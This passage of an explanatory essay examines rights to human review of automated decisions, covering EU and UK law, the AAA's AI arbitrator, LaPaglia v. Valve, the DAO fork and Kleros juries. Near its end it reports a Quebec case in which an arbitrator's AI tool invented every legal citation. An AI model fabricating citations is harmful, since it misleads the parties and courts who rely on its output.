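Finally, Huq would rather repair the system than correct its errors one person at a time. He says that a mistake is not by itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts also accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts let convicted people appeal, so the comparison supports his opponents at least as much as it supports him. An agency can also do both, improving its data for next year's claimants and returning Pell's £360.

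Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the machine would have to avoid relying on flawed data and meet the common standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his view as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the existing European right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity, but he instead wants the law to foster human agency by means that go beyond putting a person in the loop.

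### A judge that persuades

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, goes further than Huq and would let a machine decide even hard legal questions. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten human judges of average ability write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do, Volokh would accept the program as a judge, provided that engineers could protect it from hackers and the constitution allowed it.

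Volokh chooses persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct. If an opinion convinces the panel members, they believe it reached the right result, so it would be odd for them to say that its author judges badly. How the program reached the result does not matter to him. He compares the change to a promotion in a law firm, where the partners check each of a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust her judgement, and then stop.

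The comparison supports letting a program decide cases, but not making its rulings final. Judges have also earned the trust of whoever appointed them, and higher courts still reverse their rulings. A short test can also miss rare failures. A program that issues an absurd ruling in one case out of 200 has about a 95% chance of getting through ten test cases without one. If it then decides 100,000 cases, it will issue about 500 absurd rulings.

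Persuasion is also a poor test of facts. An opinion upholding Pell's refusal would convince any panel that saw only her record. Volokh anticipates this problem and proposes a separate test for fact-finding, using cases in which the organisers already know the truth. But to pass that test in a case like Pell's, a program would need her payslip. Even if his argument removes the need for a human judge, the claimant still needs a chance to present evidence.

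Another difficulty is that Volokh does not expect the opinion to explain how the machine reached its result. The program would choose the result it could defend most persuasively and then write the defence. He rightly points out that human judges often rationalise too. But if the stated reasons played no part in the ruling, a claimant could refute all of them and the program might still produce the same result with a fresh set of reasons.

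Some people object that a machine cannot be compassionate. Volokh replies that litigants need compassionate judgments, not compassionate judges, and that the panel could mark opinions for compassion as well as logic. Posner and Saran ran a similar test in *Judge AI* (2025), giving GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy swayed the judges more than precedent did, while the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. This result counts for or against the model depending on whether the judges were showing favouritism or mercy.

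### The dignity argument

All these proposals leave out something that many people think a human reviewer provides. The argument from dignity can be set out as follows:

1. A government that rules against a person must treat her as someone who can give and understand reasons.
2. It fails to do so if its ruling becomes final before anyone has considered her reasons.
3. Considering a reason means understanding it, not just producing the answer that someone who understood it would give.
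4. Machines do not understand reasons.
5. So a human being must consider her reasons before the ruling becomes final.

Huq distrusts appeals to dignity because people use the word in many senses, but this version of the argument uses it in only one. He does answer the claim that governments must let people give reasons, pointing out that legislatures change people's rights without hearing each of them and that criminal defendants mostly speak through lawyers. Neither example is decisive, because a new law does not rule on one person's case, and a defendant's lawyer puts her client's side to a judge who has to listen.

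He also argues that a human process can be more humiliating than an automated one. A welfare claimant may have to describe her debts to a powerful stranger who already dislikes her. He cites users of Woebot, a therapy program, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is a good reason not to force a human reviewer on anyone, but people can decline to use a right to one. Pell could choose the machine while another claimant asked for an official.

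The premise about understanding is the most disputed. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) supports it in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an AI system that could accurately predict a good judge's ruling would be relying on correlations, for example among patterns of syntax in legal texts. He concludes that an AI judge would be undesirable in principle, however far the technology advanced. Volokh would reply that only the output matters, not the method.

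Suppose two women apply for the heating allowance and both earn too much. One receives a clear refusal letter from an official who has read her statement. The other gets an identical letter from a program that nobody supervised. On Volokh's view, the second woman has lost nothing. People who accept the dignity argument think she has, much as a condolence letter is worth less if a program wrote it. But a condolence letter is valuable mainly because somebody thought about the death, while most people apply for a heating allowance because they want the money. Huq suspects that the wish for a human reviewer may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that the next generation may not share it.

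If the dignity argument is sound, even a machine reviewer that never made a mistake would not satisfy it, because the machine would still not understand what the claimant had told it. Many human reviewers would not satisfy it either, since a referee who signs a draft after five minutes may have understood no more of the claimant's story than the program did. The argument is therefore as much about time and attention as about being human. It also does not support a right to a human decision at the outset, because an official who considers the case properly on review would be enough.

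Dignity aside, an agency that relies on a well-calibrated model can still wrongly refuse many people. Statisticians call a model well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, which is a narrower meaning than Huq's. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 claimants a 70% chance of being ineligible, and 700 of them are. The model is perfectly calibrated, but an agency that refused all 1,000 would wrongly refuse 300. The agency couldn't tell from the scores which 300 were eligible, although many of them could prove it if asked.

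### A right to contest

Those 300 people need a reviewer who will look at their evidence and can change the result. A machine might do this well in a case like Pell's, where it only has to compare a payslip with the record. It would be less useful to a claimant whose payslip includes six months of back pay and who thinks the agency should spread it over those months. If nobody had foreseen her situation, the program would confirm that she earned too much. An agency could reasonably let a machine handle disputes about what the record should contain and have an official handle disputes about what the rule means.

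Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would add to the audits and other system-wide checks that most American proposals rely on. They examine several existing schemes, including the Fair Credit Billing Act, the American law on disputed credit card charges. A cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days, and must correct the error or explain why the bill is right within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days. She may withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The law does not give her a general right to a human reviewer. A similar right to withhold payment would have prevented the agency from starting to deduct £60 a month from Pell's wages while her challenge was pending.

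A right to contest a decision can still give people very little protection. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) warned that automation weakens hearings because people do not get meaningful notice of what the computer did, and hearing officers tend to presume that it was right. She also thought the *Eldridge* test was ill-suited to automated systems, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost but the benefit is spread over many cases. Suppose an expert would charge £50,000 to find a fault in Pell's program. No sensible tribunal would spend that on a £360 debt. But if the same fault had cost 6,000 people £360 each, the total loss would be £2.16 million, and finding the fault would cost about £8 a person.

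Citron therefore proposed replacing some adversarial hearings with an "inquisitorial" form of quality control, in which the agency has to look for faults itself instead of waiting for claimants to prove them. Huq also prefers systemic repair, but Citron would keep some of the hearings. Individual challenges can help systemic repair by exposing faults in the system and, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes, can save money in the long run. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. If the 6,000 claimants could find one another, such a right could allow them to share the expert's fee.

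### Do people think a machine's hearing is fair?

Shany (2023) studied how lawmakers and campaigners justify new human rights, using the right to a human decision as his example. He found that they have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. If people feel wronged whenever a machine judges them, political support for the right may come easily, and people may also be less willing to obey the machine's rulings.

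*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public judged the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. The proceedings also varied in whether the person got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. Other things being equal, participants thought the human judge was fairer. But a hearing and an interpretable decision made the AI judge seem fairer, and in some circumstances participants saw a robot court as no less fair than a human one. The gap was more closely related to how accurate and thorough participants thought the judge was than to whether they thought the judge understood the litigant's point of view.

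Most participants, then, do not seem to have been relying on the dignity argument. If people prefer human judges mainly because they expect them to get more cases right, better machines might change their minds. The dignity argument could still be correct, since the public can be wrong about what governments owe people. The findings also suggest that an agency could improve people's opinion of its program by offering a hearing, even if the hearing never changed a result. Experiments on perceived fairness cannot show whether a hearing is useful.

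Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) found that people thought automated public decisions were fairer when there was more human oversight. This somewhat supports a right to human review, but it also means that a referee who signs 90 draft decisions a day might reassure claimants without protecting them.

Appeals do not always reassure people. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios report a large online experiment on content moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the forms of appeal made participants see the automated decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the particular decision, but some also objected to automation or to moderation itself, which a person reviewing a single post could not resolve.

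The two sets of results are compatible. In the legal experiments, people judged a court, where they expect a hearing to matter, while many social media users already distrust the platform. An appeal that leaves users just as angry may still restore posts that the platform should not have removed, so fairness ratings are a poor way to decide whether an appeal is worth having.

### The law in Europe

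The best-known legal version of these rights is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it.

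In the first two situations, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefits agency would usually rely on this last exception, so whether a claimant can insist on a human reviewer depends largely on national legislation.

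The word "solely" gives organisations another way to avoid the rule, because they can say an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said it only produced a number, and the bank could have said a person made the decision.

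In February 2025 the court ruled on what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

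In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The new text would list the situations in which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal.

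Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This duty covers design and staffing, and does not give a person affected by a decision the right to ask for a review. Article 86 entitles that person to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but does not require the organisation to reconsider it.

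The July 2026 amendments postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as welfare, hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86, which is in a different chapter, began to apply on 2 August 2026 as originally scheduled. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027. Neither article would help someone refused by a program like Pell's, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

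Social media users have a more specific right under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. For at least six months after a platform removes a post, suspends an account or rejects a report about someone else's post, the user can complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its original decision. Under Article 21, the user can also go to a certified outside body, which must normally decide within 90 days but cannot bind the platform. The body must be independent and have relevant expertise, but the article does not expressly require a human reviewer. Small platforms are mostly exempt from both articles.

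### Britain's new default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. This in effect turned a qualified right to a human decision into a right to human review. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by automated means alone, as long as they tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply if the decision uses sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity data.

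A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The refusal of Pell's claim would qualify, because the clerk only typed a number and the program made the decision. If she lived in England, she could ask for a human to intervene, and anyone who read her payslip would see the error. But the reviewer could be another employee of the same agency.

| Rule | Who may ask | Who must review | Can the reviewer change the result? |
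|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (contract or consent) | The affected person | A human acting for the organisation | Yes, according to regulators' guidance |
| UK rules since 2026 | The affected person | A human acting for the organisation | The right to contest implies it, but the Act does not spell it out |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody outside the organisation | Staff who oversee the system | Yes, they must be able to reverse its output |
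| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Nobody; she gets an explanation | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | The user who posted or reported | The platform, under qualified staff | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same users | A certified independent body | No, it can only recommend |

None of these rules gives people a reviewer who is both independent of the organisation and able to replace its decision. Anyone who wants one has to rely on whatever tribunal or court already hears such disputes. A British claimant who missed the tribunal's deadline might still get an official to look at her case under the 2025 Act, but if the official agreed with the program, she would have no new right to go to a tribunal.

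## Agreeing in advance to a final machine ruling

Ruth Pell never agreed to let a program judge her claim, and she had no other agency to apply to. Companies that sign a contract can decide together who will settle their disputes, and they may prefer a quick, cheap machine to a slow, expensive court. The case for letting them make its rulings final runs as follows:

1. People may choose who settles a dispute about their own money.
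2. If they choose an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling both sides promise to obey, they already give up almost all appeals.
3. No difference between a machine and an arbitrator should limit this choice.
4. So people may choose a machine and give up appeals against its rulings.

Courts in most countries accept the first two premises, at least for businesses. The third is more doubtful. Volokh's view that only a judge's output matters would support it. The argument from dignity counts against it, but that argument is about what a government owes the people it rules against, and a roofer and a property developer owe each other much less.

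Some people would choose to have a machine decide their case. The legal commentator Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, writes that he would have let a "judge-bot" rule on his traffic ticket if it had offered him an immediate answer. He knew the charge, how little he stood to lose and that he could have a human judge instead, whereas someone who agrees before any dispute exists usually knows less.

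### Two companies and one customer

Suppose a roofing firm and a developer of similar size, each with a lawyer, expect to have one dispute over $40,000. Arbitration with a full appeal would cost each firm $12,000 and give the wrong result 5% of the time. A machine with no appeal would cost each firm $3,000 and be wrong 10% of the time. When they sign the contract, neither knows which firm an error would favour. If errors are equally likely to go either way, they cost each firm nothing on average, and the machine saves each firm $9,000. In return, each firm takes on an extra one-in-40 chance of wrongly losing $40,000. A firm that such a loss would bankrupt might refuse, but most would probably accept. Tennis players accept machine calls on similar terms, because they change ends and so a fault in the tracker hurts both players.

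Now suppose an online shop puts the same machine in its terms of sale, and a customer clicks "I agree" to buy a $200 coat. She hasn't read the terms and couldn't have changed them. She will have at most one dispute with the shop, while the shop will have 20,000 like it. If several machines are each wrong 10% of the time, the shop can pick one that errs in the shop's favour in 7% of cases and in the customer's favour in 3%. That machine earns the shop $160,000 more than one whose errors are evenly split. This can happen without anyone cheating, if the shop keeps renewing its contract with the vendor whose results it likes. No customer could detect the bias from her own case.

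Her click is therefore a much weaker reason to make the ruling final than the two firms' agreement. A defender of the clause could rightly say that for many small purchases, such as her coat, a final ruling in two days is worth more to the buyer than a right to sue that she would never use. That supports offering her the machine once she has a dispute, but not binding her to it at the checkout. The shop could also bind only itself. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service works in a similar way, as its decision binds the company only if the customer accepts it.

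Countries differ widely in how they treat arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax, the U.S. Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause in a mobile phone contract even though the clause stopped customers from suing as a group. British law treats an arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less.

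Consent is weaker still when a software agent accepts the terms. National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* describes agents that buy services and accept terms without anyone reviewing them at the time. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs arbitrations, supports a technical standard for recording the terms of such purchases, including how the parties want to settle disputes. A good record would prove which clause an agent accepted, but not that the agent's owner had ever thought about appeals.

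### How little review an award gets

An arbitrator's ruling, or award, is hard to overturn in the United States. Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may set an award aside if a party obtained it by corruption or fraud, if the arbitrator was clearly biased, if misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence harmed a party, or if the arbitrator exceeded their powers or failed to make a definite award. Section 11 lets a court correct errors such as an obvious miscalculation. Neither section covers an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law.

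In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that parties can't add by contract to the Act's grounds for review. Hall Street had leased a site in Oregon to the toy company Mattel and wanted Mattel to pay for cleaning up polluted well water. The two companies agreed to arbitrate and to let a court overturn the award for legal errors. The majority feared that broader review would turn arbitration into the first step in a longer court case. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought Congress had passed the Act to enforce whatever the parties agreed.

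The decision is a problem for the view that finality is legitimate because the parties consented to it, since Hall Street and Mattel had agreed to broader court review. They might have had other options, such as relying on state law or naming a second panel of arbitrators to hear an appeal. A federal appeals court held in 2013 that parties can't waive section 10 review entirely, so in that court's territory even two willing companies could not make an award completely immune from challenge. English law gives parties more freedom, because either one can ask a court for permission to appeal on a point of law unless their contract rules this out.

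Most countries follow the New York Convention of 1958 for awards that cross borders. Their courts may refuse to enforce a foreign award if, for example, the losing party could not present its case, the parties had agreed on a different kind of tribunal, or enforcement would violate public policy. Like the American Act, the convention offers no general remedy for a wrong decision.

Suppose the roofer and the developer use an AI system that drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. The American grounds might apply like this:

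| What went wrong | Most relevant ground | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misread the contract, and the arbitrator agreed with it | None | The award stands |
| The AI added up the invoices wrongly | Miscalculation | The arbitrator or a court corrects the sum |
| The AI left out the roofer's photographs, and the arbitrator never opened them | Refusing to hear evidence | The roofer might win, if it can prove this |
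| The arbitrator signed the draft without reading it | Exceeding powers | Unsettled |
| The AI learned from old awards that favoured developers | Evident partiality | Doubtful, because courts usually look for the arbitrator's own interests or ties |

In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er expects losing parties to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision or that the tribunal was not properly constituted. He thinks a public policy challenge could also succeed if nobody told the parties how much the AI did and what data it used.

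The strength of the delegation argument depends on the contract. If the contract promises that a person will review the draft and no one does, the losing side can say it didn't get the process it agreed to. Neither side can make that complaint if the contract openly provides for a program to decide alone. A court might still doubt that a program can be an arbitrator. French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons, while the American Act doesn't define "arbitrator".

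### The AAA's AI arbitrator

No large institution has yet offered arbitration by a program alone. The closest is a system that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, opened on 3 November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), engineers trained it on the association's own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. The AAA limited the system to two-party disputes that an arbitrator could settle from documents, without witnesses.

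The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its website set out a process with these main steps:

1. The claimant files the case online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree, and if it refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit arguments and evidence in turns of ten business days. The AI summarises each submission, and the parties check the summaries.
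3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. If a party objects that the arbitrator is biased, the AAA replaces them.
4. The AI summarises the whole case, and the parties comment.
5. The AI analyses the main issues, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award with brief reasons.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

After that, the parties have ten business days to point out clerical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider anything else. The award is final unless the parties agreed at the start that it would be advisory.

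The checks on the summaries are a strength. If Pell's agency had sent her a summary that gave her wage as £1,450, she would have corrected it before the program ruled. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than ordinary AAA arbitration.

The process is much less transparent towards the end. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the system, says that the parties don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or simply signed it. Under the rules they also promise not to call the arbitrator as a witness, so a party that suspected the arbitrator had simply signed the draft would find it very hard to prove.

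The American Arbitration Association (AAA) promises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page and says in its answers to common questions that the AI does not decide cases on its own. But under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The original version, the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. In February 2026 the AAA added "revising as needed", although arbitrators could already rewrite any part of the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* objects that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must examine the case. The arbitrator can override the AI and substitute a different decision, but the evidence on overrides suggests that such a power can easily go unused. The AAA could ease the worry by publishing how often arbitrators change the draft's result,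 though a low figure would be as ambiguous as it was for the Polish job centres.

Quinn Emanuel reported that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. This is weak evidence that companies distrust machines, since the product was only four months old and a party that expects to lose has little reason to choose a faster procedure. The lack of awards does make the AAA's advertised savings look provisional. The AAA claims that the system cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, figures that National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes to early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* gives a more ambitious AAA projection of 30 to 45 days for a case that would normally take 60 to 75, a saving of 40–50%. If both sides used each standard deadline in full, a case without a counterclaim would take nine weeks,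 plus the time allowed for comments on the summary. Each party may also ask for five more business days in each submission period.

The AAA has nevertheless expanded the system to commercial disputes, still limited to two parties and documents only. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers it "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and gives that party a non-binding decision. Dechert recommends using it to test a case beforehand. A company could go further and run ten versions of its argument through the simulator to find which gets the best result. If only one side can afford to do this, it has an advantage in the arbitration even though both sides agreed to the process.

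### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

A person can also get a machine's ruling without agreeing to it. A human arbitrator ruled against John LaPaglia in an ordinary AAA arbitration with Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas and New Year holidays.

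In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia's lawyers asked a federal court in California to set the award aside on the grounds that the arbitrator had committed misconduct and exceeded his powers. They alleged that he had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and had combined claims without LaPaglia's consent. They also alleged that he had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish the award before a trip.

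According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the petition pointed to statements in the award, including one about the Chinese market for PC games, that neither side had argued or supported with evidence. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one of the paragraphs, and it replied that the awkward, repetitive style suggested AI. That reply is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at detecting machine writing and many people write that way too. The unsupported statements are better evidence that something went wrong, but they don't prove that an AI was responsible. Relying on facts from outside the record would have been unfair to LaPaglia even if the arbitrator had found them himself.

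Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without considering any of this. The petition raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *Badgerow v. Walters*, a federal court can't base its jurisdiction to set aside an award on the subject of the original dispute. LaPaglia had filed exactly three months after receiving the award, the limit under the Act, so a new petition in a state court might have come too late. Most consumers' claims are worth far less than $75,000, so the people whose consent to arbitration is weakest may also find it hardest to get a federal court to review the result.

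A Canadian court did reach the question a few months later. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI to assist them but not to make the decision. The award was unusually easy to attack because anyone could check that the citations didn't exist. The same check would not expose a better tool that cited real cases and reached a plausible but wrong result.

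### A formalist judge

Before agreeing to a machine's rulings, a company might want to know how the machine differs from a human judge. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal, and it followed precedent where the federal judges had tended to be swayed by sympathy. Law students given the same task behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the rule and ignores everything else.

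A newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* offers two readings, that the judges were fallible or that they were wiser than the machine. The students make the second reading a little more plausible, because we would expect beginners to resemble the model if experience on the bench teaches people when a rule would produce an injustice. But experience might also teach judges that they can get away with following their sympathies, especially if nobody is likely to reverse them.

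Which reading is right matters less to people who can plan for a formalist. Suppose the roofer's contract requires written notice of extra work within seven days. The developer's manager tells the roofer by phone to go ahead, and the roofer sends the notice on the eighth day. A formalist would apply the deadline strictly and refuse payment, while many human arbitrators would decide that the phone call excused the delay. Two firms that know they will face a formalist can send their notices on time or write an exception for phone calls into the contract, but a customer buying a coat can do neither.

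The experiment is a thin basis for choosing a judge. It used a single case in four versions, so the 31 judges came to only about eight per version, and the model dates from 2024. It also concerned a legal question on agreed facts, whereas contractors mostly argue about facts. Posner himself doesn't expect language models to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

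### Programs that carry out their own rulings

An arbitrator's award still needs someone to pay it or a court to enforce it, but a *smart contract* carries out its own rulings. It is a program on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep), and it holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. If a crop-insurance contract pays farmers whenever a weather service reports less than 20 millimetres of rain in June, the program sends the money as soon as it receives the figure, even if the rain gauge was broken.

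The best-known test of this kind of finality was the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. On 17 June someone began draining the fund through a flaw in how it paid departing investors.

In simplified form, the program sent a departing investor her money before setting her balance to zero. The attacker had the money sent to a second program, which immediately requested another payment each time one arrived. An investor with a balance of 10 ether could collect 10, then another 10, and so on, because the first program never reached the step that set the balance to zero. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, but another rule in the code kept it locked in a separate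 fund for about a month, which gave everyone else time to argue.

Ethereum's developers proposed a *fork*, a new version of the software that would move the ether to a place where the investors could reclaim it. Supporters said that taking the ether was plainly theft, that no investor had meant to allow it, and that the fork could undo it without taking money from any bystander. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so they said letting the theft stand might endanger the whole system. They also argued that no one would have to join the fork, since people who disliked it could keep running the old software.

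Opponents replied that people used Ethereum because nobody could reverse a transaction. They warned that if developers reversed one for these investors, governments and other powerful groups would ask for reversals too. Some also thought the investors had accepted the risk of bad code and were asking for a bailout. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed he had merely used a feature of the contract and that taking the money back would be the real theft.

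The letter's argument depends on treating the code as the whole agreement. The DAO would then have been a version of Hart's "scorer's discretion", with no separate rule for the program to break. The DAO's terms did support this reading. But hardly any of the investors can have understood the code well enough to consent to this particular payment, and even the people who wrote it had missed the flaw. The investors agreed to instructions without knowing what they allowed, much as the coat buyer did.

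The fork, which reversed the program's ruling, took place on 20 July 2016. Most participants in an informal vote had supported it, though they held only a small fraction of all ether. A minority kept the original blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, where the ruling stood and the attacker kept the gains.

Very few people can appeal by getting a fork, and someone who loses $200 to a faulty smart contract has no chance of one. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, freezing more than 500,000 ether, worth well over $100 million. The owners asked for a similar rescue but never got one.

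People with such disputes can turn to human arbitrators. In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced a panel of them for this work (*AAA Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). An arbitrator can order the winner to return the money, but the order is of little use if the program has already paid someone anonymous.

Kleros, a dispute service that also runs on Ethereum, avoids this problem by putting the appeal before the payment. Suppose a customer places $1,000 in a smart contract for a web designer and then rejects the website. The contract holds the money while three jurors review the evidence and vote. Kleros draws them at random from people who have deposited Kleros tokens, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of selection. If the loser pays for an appeal, a new jury of seven decides. A second appeal goes to a jury of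 fifteen, since each jury has twice as many members as the last, plus one. The contract releases the money only when nobody appeals in time or the appeals run out.

Jurors who vote against the final result lose part of their deposits to those who voted for it. The designers hope that jurors who can't consult each other will all vote for the truth because it is the most obvious answer to agree on. Appeals strengthen this incentive, because a juror in the first round has to consider what fifteen strangers might later decide.

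If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 78% of the time, a majority of seven 87% and a majority of fifteen 95%. But if the evidence is misleading and each juror has only a 40% chance, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. Three jurors get it right 35% of the time and fifteen only 21%. A juror who sees the truth but expects the others to miss it has a financial reason to vote with them. Each appeal costs more than twice as much as the round before, so few people will pursue a small dispute beyond the first jury.

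Kleros's rulings can be enforced outside the blockchain if the parties agree. A landlord and a tenant in Mexico agreed by contract that an arbitrator would submit their dispute to a Kleros jury and adopt its decision. He did so, and a Mexican court enforced the award in 2021. Like the AAA's arbitrators, he signed a result produced elsewhere, but the parties had asked him not to change it.

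## Ordeals, oracles and fictional machines that were obeyed

Unlike the landlord and tenant in Mexico, who had signed a contract to obey a Kleros jury, most people who have obeyed an arbiter they couldn't question never signed anything. Long before computers, courts and rulers settled disputes with poison, hot iron and cold water, and the losers often accepted the results. Like programs today, these procedures seemed to take the decision away from biased or fallible people.

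### The Zande poison oracle

The Azande, a people of central Africa, used a poison called *benge* to answer questions about illness, adultery, journeys and witchcraft, which they thought caused most misfortunes. The British anthropologist E.E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and described the practice in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* catalogues one of his photographs, in which a seated man holds a fowl's beak and pours the poison in. People consulted the oracle away from their homes, often at the edge of cultivated land, to keep the consultations secret and avoid witchcraft.

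Suppose a man suspects that his neighbour is bewitching his sick son. An operator gives a chicken the poison while the man sits nearby and asks the poison to kill the bird if the neighbour is guilty and to spare it if he is not. If the bird dies, the man has to repeat the test on a second bird with the question reversed, so that the bird should live if the neighbour is guilty. If both birds die or both live, the result is void and he must try again another day.

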